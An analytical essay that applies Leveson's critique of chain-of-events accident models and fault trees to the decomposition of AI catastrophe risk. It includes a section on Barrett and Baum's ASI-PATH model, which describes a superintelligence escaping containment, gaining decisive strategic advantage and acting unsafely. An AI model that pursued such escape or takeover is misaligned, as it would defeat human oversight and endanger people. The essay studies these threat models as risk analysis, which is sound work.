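# Leveson's critique of chain-of-events accident models and its force against AI threat decomposition

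## Chains of events, fault trees and lists of prerequisites

In safety engineering, an accident model is a general account of how accidents happen. Investigators use one to work out why an aircraft crashed, and designers use one to look for ways a proposed plant could hurt people. The most common kind explains a loss as a chain of events, each leading to the next. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology granted that chains work well for relatively simple systems and for losses that begin with a broken physical part. But she argued that they fit many modern accidents badly, because those accidents come from inadequate control over interacting parts. She proposed an alternative model, STAMP, that starts from control.

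Leveson wrote about aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants, but her argument also bears on the study of catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. People who study these risks often break a threat scenario, such as an AI system seizing control from humans, into the conditions it requires. These include capabilities (what the system would have to be able to do), dispositions (what it would have to tend to do or pursue) and circumstances in the world around it. A list of prerequisites that must all be present has almost the same structure as a fault tree, the diagram that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace an accident backward to its causes. If Leveson is right about fault trees, the AI lists may have the same defects.

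How far Leveson's criticisms of event chains apply to fault trees and lists of prerequisites depends on which defect she has in mind. A diagram may be able to represent an accident that no analyst using it would have thought of. An analyst may also draw the right diagram and then put bad numbers on it. A method can have one of these faults without the other.

### How an accident model filters

Leveson observes that an accident model influences which data investigators collect and which factors they call causes. It can act as a filter that limits them to certain events and conditions, or it can prompt them to consider others they would usually leave out.

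Her example is the loss of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Nobody disputes that the pilot asked for clearance to take the approach that passes a radio beacon called Rozo, and that he then typed R into the flight management system, the computer that was navigating. He should have typed ROZO. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward mountains.

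Leveson lists seven possible links between the two events. The captain entered the waypoint without the usual check by the other pilot. The pilot changed course without verifying the effect on the flight path. The approach chart labelled Rozo with an R, while the computer needed the full name. The computer gave no warning that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest one. The airline had not trained its crews about duplicate identifiers. The company that supplied charts and databases had not told airlines that the two differed. And no worldwide standard governed how such databases name things. She says each of these fully explains the sequence as far as formal logic goes. Investigators filter them through their own accident model before anybody draws a diagram. An investigator whose model consists of human errors will probably stop at one of the first two and recommend better discipline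 in the cockpit, while one whose model includes suppliers and standards bodies will keep looking and make quite different recommendations.

Leveson describes a chain-of-events model as one that orders events over time. The chain may branch, and an analyst may use several chains in parallel. Analysts can work forward from a first event to its consequences or backward from a loss to what preceded it. She classes fault trees as a backward method. The links are nearly always direct and linear. She says analysts choose subjectively which events to include, apart from the physical events closest to the loss, and how far back to go.

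### Gates and cut sets

The standard reference on fault trees is the *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), which Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues wrote for the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls it the leading technical source on the method. The method is older than the handbook, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, name the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as its first large-scale application, alongside event trees. Event trees run forward from an initiating event and branch at each safeguard, depending on whether it works or fails.

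A fault tree begins with one unwanted outcome, called the top event. Vesely and colleagues advise choosing it carefully, because an overly general event makes the analysis unmanageable and an overly specific one gives too narrow a view of the system. Their examples range from an airliner crash that kills several hundred people to a car that does not start. The analyst builds a diagram without loops by asking what would immediately cause the top event, then asking the same about each cause until reaching basic events, which need no further breakdown.

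A basic event can be a fault in which nothing breaks. The handbook describes a drawbridge that opens as commanded, though its attendant gave the command at the wrong time. The bridge mechanism has not failed, but its opening is still a fault and can go on the tree.

Two kinds of gate join the events. An OR gate produces its output if at least one of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate only if all of them do. According to the handbook, the inputs to an AND gate together cause the output, whereas each input to an OR gate is a more specific description of the output. For example, "valve closed through human error" is one way for the valve to be closed, not a cause of "valve closed".

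A small example shows what the gates are good for. Lunt, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, a set of teaching slides, takes as top event the failure of a fire-protection system to respond to a fire, with four basic events beneath it:

- P: the pump fails to start
- N: something blocks the nozzles
- H: the heat detector misses the fire
- S: the smoke detector misses the fire

Suppose that either detector alone can set off the water. Suppose also, going beyond Lunt's tree, that one power supply feeds the pump and both detectors, and call its loss W. With a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND, the tree becomes:

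No water = P + N + W

No detection = (H + W) · (S + W)

Top event = No water + No detection

Multiplying out the middle line gives H·S + H·W + W·S + W·W. The last term is just W, since an event that occurs together with itself has simply occurred. Both H·W and W·S include W, which is enough alone, so they drop out as well. That leaves W + H·S, and the whole tree reduces to:

Top event = P + N + W + H·S

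Each term on the right is a minimal cut set, a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to produce the top event. Of the four minimal cut sets, three contain a single event and the fourth is the pair of detector failures. H and W together would also defeat the system, but that pair is not minimal because W alone is enough. The power supply appears in three places in the tree but only once in the result. Each detector can back up the other if one fails on its own, but a loss of power disables both.

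The same algebra gives the smallest combinations of events whose absence guarantees safety, which the handbook calls minimal path sets. Here there are two, {P, N, W, H} and {P, N, W, S}. If a tree consists of one AND gate, the absence of any single input is enough, and much of the appeal of AI threat decomposition comes from that property.

According to Vesely and colleagues, a fault tree models only the faults that the analyst judges most credible, not every possible cause of failure. The fire tree omits a closed water main, so no algebra on the tree can reveal that cause. Once an analyst thinks of it, they can add it as one more input to an OR gate. Vesely and colleagues also stress that a fault tree is a qualitative model, which people often quantify but which is complete without numbers.

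### The same structure in AI: ASI-PATH

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) applies this notation directly to AI. Its model, ASI-PATH, concerns an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The ASI would arise from a "seed AI" that builds successively better versions of itself, a process called takeoff. The model is dated, since it was made before large language models dominated the field, but it shows the structure unusually clearly.

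At the top sits a major global catastrophe. An AND gate beneath it has two inputs: a superintelligence holds a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to achieve complete world domination, and its actions are unsafe. Each input expands through a further AND gate into three conditions:

1. Superintelligence from AI takeoff is possible.
2. Humans create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, containment being any measure that keeps the AI from gaining decisive advantage.
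4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

All six conditions must hold, so at this level of detail the tree has exactly one minimal cut set, which contains all six. Conditions 1 to 3 concern how an AI comes to have the power, and conditions 4 to 6 concern what it then does with that power.

The OR gates lower down turn this one cut set into seven, because Barrett and Baum list seven routes to the seed AI. It might be a general intelligence that emerges from a network of AIs, a general intelligence of another origin, a specialist in AI research that is below human level at most other things, a partial imitation of the brain, some other novel design, or a complete emulation of a human brain. A catch-all branch covers anything else. Each route yields its own cut set, and all seven sets share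 the other five conditions. Six of the sets have six members, while the brain-emulation set has eight, because emulation requires three steps (scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the simulation). Preventing brain emulation would therefore remove only one cut set, whereas preventing any one of the five shared conditions would remove all seven.

Three of the seven routes are labelled "other". These three keep the tree formally complete, because any seed AI falls under one of the seven, but they give the analyst nothing to look for.

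The choice of gate matters as much as the choice of events, and the paper is inconsistent about one gate. It states that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but the next sentence explains this as a seed AI taking off *and* the result escaping containment. The paper gives six ways for takeoff limits to fail and two ways for the later containment to fail, which makes eight routes to condition 3 under OR and twelve pairs under AND. Combined with the seven kinds of seed AI, the tree has 56 minimal cut sets under OR or 84 under AND, if the remaining conditions count as single events. The AND version has more cut sets, but each requires one more event. AND is probably the intended gate, because under OR a superintelligence that humans had securely confined would still count as a failure of containment.

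In one part of the tree, the authors label two gates "AND/OR?" because they do not know whether safe goals require several measures together or whether any one would do. The first gate joins measures built into the seed AI with measures taken during takeoff. The second joins four kinds of built-in measure: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training, and a remainder. If the measures taken during takeoff count as one item, two AND gates would make the arrangement very robust, because human attempts would fail only if all five items failed (a single cut set with five members). The arrangement would be very fragile with two OR gates, since any one failure would be enough (five cut sets with one member each).

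Barrett and Baum leave assigning probabilities to later work, but they claim that analysing pathways to a superintelligence catastrophe is not fundamentally different from analysing pathways to other technological catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues are less comfortable applying classical risk assessment to AI. They point out that it assumes analysts can broadly identify and specify failure modes in advance, and they judge this a poor fit for language models, whose decision logic is opaque and which work in open-ended settings.

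This kind of decomposition is still in use. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) cites Barrett and Baum's fault-tree work and writes fast AI catastrophe as a formula of ANDs and ORs over six conditions. These range from the existence of a superintelligent agent, through its knowledge and its control over the world, to the misuse of what it can then do.

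### Three readings of one list

A list such as the six conditions of ASI-PATH can mean at least three things: a sequence in time, a set of logically necessary conditions, or a product of probabilities. Writers often switch between these meanings without saying so, and an objection that refutes one may not affect the others.

The list can be read as a sequence of events in time. Barrett and Baum describe such a sequence before they draw any tree. In it, humans create a seed AI, it improves itself, one or more superintelligences result, these gain decisive advantage, and they use that advantage to cause a catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps step-by-step pathways for six kinds of risk, leading from a hazard through an event to its consequences. Luuk also says his chain makes temporal order explicit.

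An ordinary AND gate does not specify the order in which its inputs occur. Vesely and colleagues provide a special gate, PRIORITY AND, for faults that must occur in a given sequence, but say it is seldom needed in practice. The six conditions of ASI-PATH cannot be arranged by date, because the possibility of takeoff is a standing fact with no date, and human attempts to make the goals safe may fail before or during takeoff. The six-condition tree is different from the five-step story in the same paper.

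An analyst who lists **logically necessary conditions** claims that the top event, as the analyst has defined it, cannot occur unless all of them hold. Barrett and Baum limit their top event to catastrophes from AI that improves itself recursively, so a catastrophe from any other AI falls outside their tree and is not a counterexample. They also assume, while calling the position contestable, that humanity's loss of control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. For anyone who rejects that assumption, a catastrophe requires only the first three conditions, and the tree no longer includes the AI's goals or any safeguard that works through them.

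Necessary conditions are also easy to confuse with sufficient ones. Luuk offers his formula as a sufficient condition for fast catastrophe. If one part of it does not hold, we are not necessarily safe, because there may be other routes to catastrophe. Researchers also have not settled which prerequisites belong on such a list. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no clear consensus on which capabilities and propensities (its word for dispositions) an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, on the sub-capabilities that make these up, or on the levels at which they become dangerous.

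**A product of probabilities.** This reading goes back to the Reactor Safety Study, which, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, broke a complex failure into sub-events, assigned each a probability and propagated the numbers through the logic. For six conditions C1 to C6 the correct expression is:

P(all six) = P(C1) × P(C2 given C1) × … × P(C6 given C1 to C5)

Multiplying six separately estimated probabilities gives the probability that all six conditions hold only in special cases, most simply when the conditions are independent. According to the handbook, an analyst building a fault tree should similarly define the second input as "B given the occurrence of A" when the first fault changes the system. Even when calculated correctly, the probability that all six conditions hold may differ from the probability of the catastrophe. It is an upper bound on that probability if the conditions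 are necessary, a lower bound if they are only jointly sufficient, and equal to it if they are both.

Suppose a critic shows that an AI system would gain influence over its developers long before it became superintelligent, and would use that influence to weaken containment and speed up its own improvement. The five-step story would then have its events in the wrong order and would describe a feedback loop as a linear sequence. The six conditions may still all be necessary. The product formula would also still hold, because it doesn't depend on the order of the conditions, but anyone who estimated its factors based on the old story should estimate them again.

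Another critic might show that a hurried developer would tend to get both containment and goal safety wrong. That would undermine a calculation that treated the two failures as independent, but it would not affect whether both are required or which comes first.

If the same catastrophe could happen without one of the six conditions, the list would no longer be a set of necessary conditions, and the product could no longer be treated as an upper bound. The story could still accurately describe one route among several.

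## Leveson's argument and the charge that it attacks a caricature

Leveson's 2004 paper begins with changes in what engineers build, of which the spread of digital control matters most to her argument. Engineers traditionally guarded against a broken part by installing a spare. She says this does little against accidents that involve software, and can add risk by making the system more complicated. NASA once tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its computer-based control system to protect against software errors. All the software problems in flight testing came from the system that managed the two versions, rather than from the much simpler control software.

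Leveson accepts event chains for simpler cases, where they lead engineers to sensible remedies. Engineers can prevent an accident by removing an event from the chain or by adding conditions that must hold at the same time for the accident to happen. Stronger parts make an event less likely, and backup parts add what she calls AND gates. She objects that these remedies do nothing about four other sources of accidents.

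### What event chains leave out

Leveson lists organisational factors first. She says studies have found management's commitment to safety, and the safety culture of a company or industry, to be the most important factor in accidents. She does not name the studies at that point, so the ranking rests on her word. But an analyst who thinks in events would understandably miss such a factor, because nobody can place a culture before or after an event such as the opening of a valve.

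Leveson then turns to system accidents, which arise from interactions among parts that may all be working as specified. In her example, a chemical reactor overheated even though its computer met its requirements exactly. She says most accidents involving software are of this kind, and she calls the "Software Fails" boxes in many fault trees useless and misleading. Software is a design with no physical parts to wear out, so it is unclear what its failure would consist of, and someone reading the box would not know what to look for.

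Leveson objects to the usual definition of human error, which counts any departure from a prescribed procedure as an error. Operators almost never follow written procedures exactly, because they are trying to get the work done in the time they have. Workers who want to put pressure on management without striking can "work to rule", and following every instruction to the letter may bring production close to a halt. So after an accident, investigators can easily find somebody who broke a rule, and Leveson is not surprised that they attribute 70 to 80 percent of accidents to operators. She would rather they studied what shaped the operators' behaviour, such as their goals, workload and the information in front of them.

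Finally, chain-of-events models omit adaptation. People and organisations adjust to pressure for lower costs and higher output, and their safeguards tend to decay in the process. This happened over several years at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal.

These omissions differ in kind. Culture and slow decay are awkward to express as events. By contrast, analysts add human error to their chains too readily and then look no further. A fault tree can represent software that does the wrong thing at the wrong moment, since the *Fault Tree Handbook* already counts a drawbridge that opens on a mistimed command as a fault. Analysts miss such software failures because they don't think of them, not because the notation can't express them.

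### STAMP: constraints in place of events

STAMP stands for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its basic unit is the safety constraint, a condition the system must always satisfy, such as keeping the power off while the access door is open. Accidents happen when the system's controls do not enforce these constraints adequately. An investigator asks which constraints the system violated and why the existing controls did not prevent it. The reason may be that a part broke or that nobody had thought to impose a needed constraint.

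Enforcing a constraint takes a controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation. Leveson borrows four requirements for one from the cybernetician Ashby:

- a goal
- some means of affecting the system
- a model of the system
- a way to find out what state the system is in

A household thermostat meets all four in a rudimentary way, with a model of only one or two variables. An air traffic controller needs a far richer model. Leveson calls this the process model, and she thinks accidents, especially system accidents, most often happen when it no longer matches reality. For example, a computer may retract the landing gear because it has not registered that the aircraft is on the ground.

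In these terms, the pilots in the Cali crash had a wrong process model because they did not understand how the computer labelled its beacons. They also lacked feedback that could have corrected it. The cockpit displays left out waypoints behind the aircraft, which helped keep the crew from realising that they had already passed the beacon they were looking for.

Leveson stacks control loops in levels. Her general diagram, which she bases on the United States, has Congress and the state legislatures at the top. Below them come regulators, industry associations, insurers, unions and courts, then company management, then project and operations managers, and at the bottom the people and machines that run the physical process. The diagram shows two such stacks side by side, one for developing the system and one for operating it. Each level imposes constraints on the level below and needs feedback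 about whether they are working. The same kinds of flaw can occur at every level. A controller may issue inadequate commands, others may carry out its commands badly, or its feedback may be missing, late or wrong, as when a regulator receives no incident reports or a pilot has an incomplete display.

Delays also matter because a new standard can take years to write. Leveson observes that when technology changes quickly, the lower levels may have to supplement or modify the controls imposed from above.

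All seven explanations of the Cali crash appear in her STAMP analysis, each at the level where it operated. An analyst doesn't have to choose between the unchecked keystroke and the missing worldwide standard, because they are problems at different levels, the cockpit and the industry. Her early evidence that STAMP works was encouraging but informal, and it came from the people who developed it. She and her colleagues applied STAMP to a friendly-fire incident over Iraq, a lost satellite and a contaminated water supply in Canada, and judged the resulting models more complete than the official reports.

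### The case as she puts it now

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson presented STAMP as an extension of the older view. STAMP keeps the traditional chain of failure events and adds causes that the chain leaves out. She now sorts causes into three levels, labeled "what", "who and how", and "why".

Her illustration is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. The "what" is a reaction between ethylbenzene and catalyst pellets during a restart, which raised the pressure faster than the relief devices could handle. The middle level includes the operators, who increased the heat, and an automated control system configured for normal running, not startup. The "why" is much broader. Scientists had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Operators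 without the necessary experience wrote the startup instructions, and no safety engineer reviewed them. Government inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper.

Leveson argues that the events at the lowest level are usually specific to one accident, while the factors at the highest level recur throughout an organisation or industry. Correcting those factors should therefore prevent more accidents.

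Leveson says in her slides *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* that no causality model is right or wrong, and that models differ only in how effective and useful they are. So she does not claim that STAMP is true and event chains are false. In her 2026 paper, she even accepts that the process industry might choose something other than STAMP, so long as it updates its tools.

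By this standard, a good reply to her has to show that analysts who use fault trees generally fit management pressure or software requirements into them, not just that a skilled analyst could. The same standard applies to her, and experiments would have to show whether people find more hazards with STAMP. She acknowledges that researchers have made very few scientific comparisons between her hazard analysis method and HAZOP, the method that the process industry commonly uses.

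### Who chooses the events

Leveson argues that analysts choose subjectively which events to include, and that their choice of the conditions linking one event to the next is even more subjective. Since something always preceded the "initiating event", the root cause they name depends on the rule they used to decide where to stop.

The Cali example is about the links. Leveson quotes a cause from the official report, which is the crew's failure to go back to basic radio navigation when computer-assisted navigation became confusing and demanded too much work. That sentence mentions the confusing navigation only as the circumstance in which the crew failed. An airline that read no further would have no reason to ask its supplier about the chart and the database.

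How far investigators trace an accident's causes depends on their purpose. If they want someone to blame, they tend to stop once they find a suitable person, but preventing the next accident requires knowing why that person's action seemed reasonable at the time. When Leveson reviewed recent aerospace accidents involving software, she found that most of the reports went no further than blaming someone, usually the operators.

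Leveson's *Safety-III*, a paper on health care, describes a real case in which a nurse did not give a patient a required drug before surgery, and the patient suffered as a result. In a traditional analysis, her omission would be the root cause. After the third such occurrence, investigators applied Leveson's methods and found that this type of surgery was new to the hospital and that similar operations had never required the drug. Nobody had told the nurse about the change, the usual conversation between doctor and nurse did not cover it, and the electronic record did not specify who was responsible for giving the drug. Everyone assumed that somebody else was doing it. The chain of events that ends with the nurse is accurate, but replacing her would have left all these conditions in place.

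In her slides, Leveson adds a political motive for choosing a particular root cause. Because the choice is arbitrary, people can use it to draw attention away from powerful interests. She quotes Boeing's chief executive, who said after the two 737 MAX crashes that accidents always involve a chain of events, and that Boeing could break this one with a software fix to the aircraft's stabilisation system. Leveson agrees that the software needed fixing, but she also asks about competition from Airbus, the resources of the Federal Aviation Administration, and rules that had gradually given Boeing more autonomy. She says she was speculating, since the accident reports had not yet come out. Her questions don't prove anything about the crashes, but they show how a company can describe a chain of events truthfully and still end the inquiry at the point that suits it.

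Every investigation has to leave things out, so subjectivity alone is a weak objection. It becomes a serious one when the choice of what to leave out determines what people repair, as at Cali and in the hospital. With STAMP, someone still has to decide which losses matter and how much to include in the control structure, and the result depends on that person's skill. But starting from a STAMP diagram with boxes for the company and the regulator reminds the analyst to consider both, because any box left blank is visible.

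### Why AI lists tend to stop at the model

Somebody also decides what goes on a list of AI prerequisites. Barrett and Baum's six conditions are a fair test of Leveson's argument because Barrett and Baum set out their choices openly. Three of the six concern people: humans create a seed AI, containment fails, and human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail. None of the six mentions a company, a manager or a regulator.

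"Containment fails" and "human attempts fail" are somewhat like Leveson's "Software Fails" box. Barrett and Baum break both down further, but knowing that the measure for stable goals failed doesn't explain why its designers got it wrong or why anyone released the system anyway. Those questions belong to the level Leveson calls "why".

Stopping at the model probably has several causes, none of which requires bad faith. Asking what an AI system would need in order to take over focuses attention on the system, much as asking what the pilot did focuses an accident investigation on the pilot. Models are also easier to test than institutions. Evaluators can set a model a task and see whether it succeeds, but they have no comparable way to measure whether a company's managers would postpone a profitable release. And when a developer draws up the list of dangers, it is in roughly Boeing's position.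 It can change its own model directly, and it has less reason to list its own commercial pressures.

The logic of the list is another reason, and I think the most important one for this subject, so it deserves spelling out.

An entry belongs under an AND gate only if the top event cannot happen without it. Haste by the developer and weak regulation do not meet this requirement, because a careful developer could also fail and a strong regulator might be deceived. An analyst who applies the rule correctly will therefore leave both off the list, even if they make several listed conditions much more likely.

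These omissions hinder the search for remedies, though they do not damage the logic. If Barrett and Baum's six conditions are necessary, they remain so when a seventh is left out. But a reader whose list ends at the model will look for remedies in the model and its containment. Given a control structure, the same reader would ask who had the authority to delay the release, what test results reached that person, and whether a regulator could have overruled the decision. An analyst could add the answers to the tree, beneath the failure of human attempts to make the goals safe, but nothing in the notation prompts anyone to do so.

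### The defence of the Swiss cheese model

The sharpest replies to Leveson come from defenders of the psychologist James Reason. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, a system's safeguards are slices of cheese, their weaknesses are holes, and an accident occurs when the holes line up. In a later book, Leveson wrote that Reason had merely reinvented the domino model, which H. W. Heinrich published in 1931. In Heinrich's model, a person's background leads to a personal fault, then to an unsafe act, an accident and an injury, like a row of falling dominoes.

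Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, an essay for a volume in Reason's honour, calls this a serious error. He takes five claims about the Swiss cheese model from Leveson's book and rejects them all:

- that each failure leads directly to the next
- that there is a single root cause
- that the emphasis falls on human error
- that the model discounts systemic factors
- that it overlooks foundations laid years before the accident

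He answers the last four from Reason's 1997 book. The book's fuller diagram traces unsafe acts back to workplace and organisational conditions, which may lie dormant for years. It also shows how such conditions can defeat the safeguards without any error by front-line staff. Hopkins gives the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* as examples, since the crews did nothing wrong and management made the decisive choices before launch.

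Hopkins answers the claim about chains by distinguishing two senses of "cause". In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is *sufficient* to bring down the last if nothing else changes. In Reason's model, the failure of one safeguard does not cause the next to fail, and the next will normally hold. Each failure is *necessary*, in that the accident would not have happened without it, but none is sufficient alone. Hopkins calls such failures "but-for" causes.

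Hopkins seems to be right on this point, and his distinction applies directly to fault trees. Leveson's slides define an arrow in an event chain as meaning "necessary and sufficient", so that the second event happens if and only if the first one did. She then argues that by this logic smoking does not cause lung cancer, since some smokers never get it and some people who get it never smoked. But in a fault tree, an input to an OR gate is sufficient for the output without being necessary, and an input to an AND gate is necessary without being sufficient. An analyst could resolve the puzzle by putting "smoking and susceptibility" under an OR gate beside other causes of the disease. A list of AI prerequisites has the form of an AND gate, so this objection does not apply to it. The 2004 paper is more careful, since it allows chains to branch and the four omissions it describes do not depend on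 the definition in the slides.

By the same distinction, the seven explanations of the Cali accident look more like but-for causes than rivals, though Leveson makes them sound like rivals by saying that each fully accounts for the sequence of events. If the other pilot had checked the entry, or if the chart and the database had agreed, the aircraft might well not have turned toward the mountains. All seven explanations can be true together, and both sides would want an investigator to report them all.

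Hopkins says less against the charge of subjectivity, and in effect he accepts it. He notes that any accident has infinitely many but-for causes. An injured worker would have been unharmed if he had stayed at home that day, but knowing this is of little use. Hopkins recommends concentrating on causes that are "within the capacity of someone to control". This rule is sensible, but its result depends on who "someone" is. An airline can change its training, but only an international body can standardise the names in navigation databases. If "someone" includes everybody with influence, all seven explanations of the crash qualify, but if it means the crew, only two do. For AI, a developer can control its model and a legislature can control the developer, so the rule is of little help until we know who will act on the list.

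### The picture and the theory behind it

Larouzee and Le Coze, in *Good and bad reasons* (2020), make a related complaint with more historical detail. Reason and his collaborators published several versions of the model over about ten years. The engineer John Wreathall drew the overlapping planes in 1987, and Reason added the holes. The best-known version comes from a 2000 article in the *British Medical Journal*, where Reason simplified the model for medical readers. As far as Larouzee and Le Coze know, the critics address only that version. A 1995 version describes an accident as a loss of control over risks and has double-headed arrows for feedback, which brings it close to Leveson's own view. Reason soon abandoned it, and Larouzee and Le Coze know of no later work that uses it.

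Larouzee and Le Coze's history supports Hopkins on organisational factors, since Reason's models include senior decision-makers. It supports him less on feedback, where Leveson's criticism does not depend on a caricature. They grant that Reason's account suggests only a loose connection between what individuals do and how the whole system behaves. They regard the alternative, in which people's adaptations combine through circular causes, as more explicit.

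Larouzee and Le Coze also report a survey by Perneger (2005), which asked health professionals who regularly used the Swiss cheese picture what its elements meant. Respondents correctly took the slices for barriers and the holes for failures, but only half read the arrow correctly, and only 30 percent recognised that a hole could be an active error. Most thought that mending a hole would make the system safer, while few chose adding another barrier. Larouzee and Le Coze value the picture's flexibility because it gives people from different professions something to discuss. But if the picture is judged by its usefulness, Reason's text can't correct misreadings by people who have seen only the picture. The same probably applies to AI threat decomposition, because someone who reads only the six conditions will never see many of the details in Barrett and Baum's full diagram.

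Reason himself raised a different worry, which bears on Leveson's remedy. He wrote in 1997 that attention may have shifted too far toward causes remote from the accident in time and place. Other critics, whom Larouzee and Le Coze quote, warned that investigations could become a witch-hunt for distant offenders when the main factor was an ordinary mistake. Leveson has an answer to the fear of a witch-hunt, because she insists that the purpose of an analysis is not to blame anyone, including management. She has less of an answer to the concern that including remote causes dilutes the analysis. An engineer who has to decide this week how to contain an AI model may learn little from an analysis that traces the danger to the legislature.

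Hopkins accuses Leveson of attacking a straw man. He uses her own definition of the fallacy, from a paper in which she accused another safety theorist, Erik Hollnagel, of committing it. She repeats the substance of that complaint in *Safety-III*, objecting that Hollnagel portrays ordinary safety work as a reaction to accidents, although engineers have always tried to prevent them.

Leveson's 2026 paper on loss prevention cites neither Hopkins nor Reason, but it narrows the gap between her position and theirs. If STAMP contains the older model and adds to it, then people can accept STAMP without believing that barriers or AND gates were a mistake. Hopkins finds nothing wrong with her approach and considers it very similar to Reason's. He also concedes in a footnote that safeguards are often not fully independent of one another, but says this is not the fault of the model. Even if he is right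 about that, the dependence is a problem for anyone who wants to multiply the probabilities on a list of prerequisites.

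## Accidents in which every component works as specified

Hopkins's defence of Reason concerns accidents in which several safeguards fail, but in some of Leveson's best examples, by her account, nothing failed. These accidents are a harder test for fault trees than the Cali crash, because an analyst who looks only for failures would find none.

### The batch reactor

The reactor made its product in batches at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a reflux condenser, which cools the vapour from the reaction and returns it as liquid.

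Sensors around the plant reported problems to the computer. The programmers had instructions to make the computer respond to any fault in the plant by leaving every control as it was and sounding an alarm. The rule is appealing because a computer that reacts to a fault it was not designed to handle could easily make matters worse.

Leveson describes what happened one day:

1. Catalyst went into the reactor, which meant that the reaction would need cooling.
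2. The computer had just started to increase the flow of cooling water, which was still low.
3. A signal reached the computer that a gearbox was low on oil.
4. The computer sounded the alarm and held all its controls where they were, including the water.
5. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

The signal was dangerous only because it came after the reaction had started but before the cooling water was flowing fast enough. Even the relief valve worked as specified, releasing the contents before the pressure grew too high.

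Leveson concludes that no component failed and that more reliable components would not have prevented the loss. The first conclusion needs qualifying, because she does not say whether the gearbox was really short of oil. If it was, it may have leaked. Otherwise, the sensor probably gave a false reading. Most engineers would call either a component failure. But the accident did not depend on one, because the rule covered every fault, and an accurate warning about something trivial would also have kept the water flow from changing. A better gearbox or sensor would have removed only one of the many signals that could have had this effect.

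In her later book *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) gives a similar account of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed while trying to land on Mars. Its landing legs produced brief spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. But the programmers followed requirements under which such signals meant the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut down the descent engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the spacecraft's designers had not considered how the two would interact.

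### Safety belongs to the system

Leveson concludes from these cases that safety and reliability are different properties. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A component fails when it does not or cannot perform its intended function, which the requirements define. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning events that involve an unplanned and unacceptable loss.

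Leveson illustrates the difference between reliability and safety with a valve. Engineers can work out how reliable a valve is by studying the valve itself, provided they state the conditions of use, but whether it is safe depends on what it is connected to. She calls statements about a valve's safety meaningless without that context, since the same valve may be safe in one plant and dangerous in another. In the English reactor, a reliable valve would have stayed where the computer left it and kept the cooling water low.

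A system can also be safe without being reliable. A fail-safe design stops harmlessly when its parts break. Operators who ignore the written procedure are unreliable by definition, but Leveson notes that they have often prevented accidents by doing so. She says that following their training led operators into the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. Engineers sometimes have to trade reliability against safety. A stronger tank will burst less often, but it may burst at a higher pressure and do more damage.

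Every component worked as specified only because somebody wrote the specifications too narrowly. If the computer's requirements had included keeping the reactor cool at all times, the same behaviour would have been a failure. Leveson would agree, because she locates the mistake in the design of the system. The distinction between a component failure and a design mistake still matters in practice, because testers who compared the computer with its actual requirements would have passed it, and could have done so for years without learning that the requirements were wrong.

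Leveson applies the same distinction to organisations. Her example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized after leaving Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable, and she says each decided reliably on the information available. The car deck had no dividing walls, so water could run to one side. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them. To keep to the schedule, the first officer had left the deck before anyone closed the doors.

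This is a weaker example than the reactor, because the assistant boatswain was asleep in his cabin when he should have closed the doors. His absence was not enough to sink the ship, since a sister ship had once made the same crossing safely with its doors open. Many accidents probably combine an ordinary failure with decisions that were reasonable when people made them. Cases with no component failure are useful because they isolate the part of the problem that better components cannot solve.

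### Faults that are not failures

Defenders of fault trees can answer that their method never required anything to break. Vesely and colleagues distinguish a *failure* from a *fault*, a broader term that includes all failures. If a relay does not close when it receives a voltage, it has failed. If it closes at the wrong time because something upstream did not function properly, the relay has not failed, but its closing is a fault.

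Besides the drawbridge, Vesely and colleagues give an example from the American Civil War. General Beauregard sent an officer a message by a mounted messenger, then an amended message by a second rider, and later a further amendment by a third. All three riders arrived, but in the wrong order, and this harmed Beauregard's side in the battle. Vesely and colleagues say that the event was a fault even though no failure occurred. Their fault-tree manual thus described a small system accident more than twenty years before Leveson's paper.

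They go on to sort the faults of a component into three classes:

- A *primary* fault occurs under conditions the component should withstand, as when a tank with a defective weld bursts below its design pressure.
- A *secondary* fault occurs under conditions beyond the design, as when a sound tank bursts because the pressure is too high.
- A *command* fault is the proper operation of a component at the wrong time or in the wrong place, as when an arming device in a warhead closes early because it received an erroneous signal.

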